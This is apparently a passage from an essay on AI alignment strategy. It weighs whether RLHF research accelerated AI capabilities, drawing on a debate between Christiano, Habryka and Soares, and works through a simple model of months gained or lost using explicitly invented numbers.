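Christiano defended some improvements to RLHF, but he wanted researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure, such as a model knowing what people want but doing something else, or human raters being unable to check the answer to a question. By this standard, a reward model that merely raises customer ratings would not count as progress on alignment.

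He also conceded that he had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in size. Most of the follow-up research did not work well even with GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on methods better suited to small models in the meantime, in which case the early start on RLHF gained them less than he had hoped.

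### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was Christiano's main critic in the comments on his post. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He did not believe that others would soon have used RLHF in the same way. He said that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF training, and he set it aside because many of its staff had worked at OpenAI.

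Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

Two earlier OpenAI models offer a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano cited comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them. A commenter who used the models most days found that the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another commenter, who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT far better at it. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may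 also have changed the training data between the models.

Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known for hostile replies in early 2023. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if that was right, RLHF was what made such a product fit to sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. A third suggested that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but does more to prevent bad ones. Ordinary quality tests would then understate its importance to a company deciding whether to release a model.

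Some of the disagreement about money was a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting between $200 billion and $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano accepted as plausible. They still disagreed about how much sooner artificial general intelligence would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra $10 billion would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does. He was even more worried that Google and Microsoft would now compete with each other, which could make regulation harder.

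If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought general AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would attribute much less to RLHF. Both were guessing, and neither gave a comparable figure for how much RLHF had improved safety.

Another commenter on the same post argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by raising capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits. This answers the commenter's argument, which left out the benefits. But by the same reasoning, developing RLHF sooner also brings forward the commercial gains, because it helps everyone who uses it.

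### Soares's warning about time

Soares had raised a different objection in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Researchers sometimes told him their work was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought most work defended this way did more harm than good, because some alignment research can't be sped up by adding people.

He imagined that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at once. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. All four can proceed side by side, so the whole task takes at least 25 years. If general AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. If a project completes all 900 person-years of divisible work but brings general AI forward by two years, it leaves only 24 years for work that takes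 25. Alignment then fails, even though the project did 90% of the research.

Soares thought that observing how existing systems behave is mostly work that can be divided among many people, while finding the right concepts mostly has to be done in sequence. Value learning includes both. A company can hire more raters and compare more reward models, but hiring can't easily speed up a theory of human values. Steiner's difficulty in finding tasks for graduate students suggests that his research is sequential. Soares didn't oppose all research that might advance capabilities, and he was more favourable to some theoretical work of that kind. But he wanted researchers to be careful about publishing anything likely to bring general AI closer.

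Several replies questioned whether the example resembles the real situation. One reader asked Soares for numbers, since nearly everything people do affects when general AI arrives, and other effects, such as how developers come to think about safety, may matter more. This reader cared most about the time between roughly understanding how general AI will work and facing a strongly superintelligent system, and guessed that each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. Another reader expected the period to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood it.

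Another reply was that people may not need a complete theory of alignment. Practical methods good enough for systems about as capable as humans could be enough if those systems then helped to align their successors, but the methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step. RLHF suits this approach much better than it suits the search for a complete theory. Christiano and his critics disagree about whether RLHF can stay ahead of capabilities.

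Someone else asked whether building general AI also requires research that must be done in sequence. If it does, capabilities work that can be split among many people would not make general AI arrive sooner, and Soares's two-year loss would disappear. They suspected Soares would say that general AI needs few new ideas, in which case extra money and staff would make it arrive sooner. Since 2022 the field has grown through larger models and greater spending, which makes it look more likely that few new ideas are needed.

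Other readers pointed out that engineers often work in parallel, citing the rapid technical progress of wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it. That seems more accurate for ambitious value learning than for RLHF, where researchers can already state a target and measure progress towards it.

### Counting in months

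We can compare these arguments with a simple model. Let $s$ be the number of months by which research brings forward the safety work that people need before dangerous systems arrive, and $c$ the number of months by which it brings forward those systems. The research gives people $s - c$ extra months, so it helps only if $s$ is greater than $c$. In Soares's example, $c$ is 24 and $s$ is 0, because people were never waiting for the divisible work.

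If other people would have done the same research at the same time, it makes no difference. With probability $q$ of that happening, the expected gain is $(1-q)(s-c)$. A high $q$ makes the gain or loss smaller but can't turn one into the other. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore no defence of research that would otherwise do harm, unless other people would have produced the capability gain without the safety benefit. To allow for this, let $q_s$ be the chance that others would have supplied the safety benefit and $q_c$ the chance that they would have supplied the capability gain. The expected gain in months is then

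$$(1-q_s)\,s - (1-q_c)\,c.$$

For a production reward model, both probabilities are close to 1 and the result is close to zero. The next two cases use invented numbers to show how the calculation works.

Suppose that a safety team invents a sample-efficient reward learner that brings safety work forward by 2 months and dangerous systems by 3. If nobody else would have invented it, the result is a loss of 1 month. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a company would have achieved the same capability gain, but only a 30 per cent chance that safety researchers would have had the benefit:

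$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.8$$

The research is now worth 0.8 months. If both chances are 80 per cent, it costs 0.2 months.

The result depends on the gap between the two probabilities. If $q_s$ is 30 per cent, the research breaks even when $q_c$ is about 53 per cent. A gap this large is believable if the company would have kept the method secret, because it would have gained the capability while safety researchers elsewhere got nothing. If the company would have published the method, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the team should not release it. The team could also share the method only with other safety researchers, which would reduce $c$ and perhaps keep most of $s$.

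The second case is a theory of human values. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of being finished and adopted before dangerous systems arrive, and would then be worth 12 months of safety work. It brings dangerous systems forward by a quarter of a month whether or not it succeeds, and nobody else is working on it. The expected gain is

$$0.05 \times 12 - 0.25 = 0.35$$

months, or about eleven days.

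The project's value depends almost entirely on its chance of succeeding in time, and it breaks even at about 2 per cent. If dangerous systems are five years away and the theory needs 25, that chance is close to zero and the project is a small loss. If such systems are 40 years away, it could be one of the best investments available. The probability that others would do the work anyway hardly matters, because so few people are trying.

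Adoption matters as much as discovery, and developers are more likely to adopt a theory that also improves their products. Suppose researchers develop the theory into a practical training method, which raises the chance of success from 5 to 15 per cent but brings dangerous systems forward by a month. The expected gain rises to $0.15 \times 12 - 1 = 0.8$ months, even though the acceleration is four times as large. Steiner's hope that value learning will let developers make systems safe with little sacrifice relies on this kind of effect. That effect would disappear if developers adopted only the parts that improve their products.
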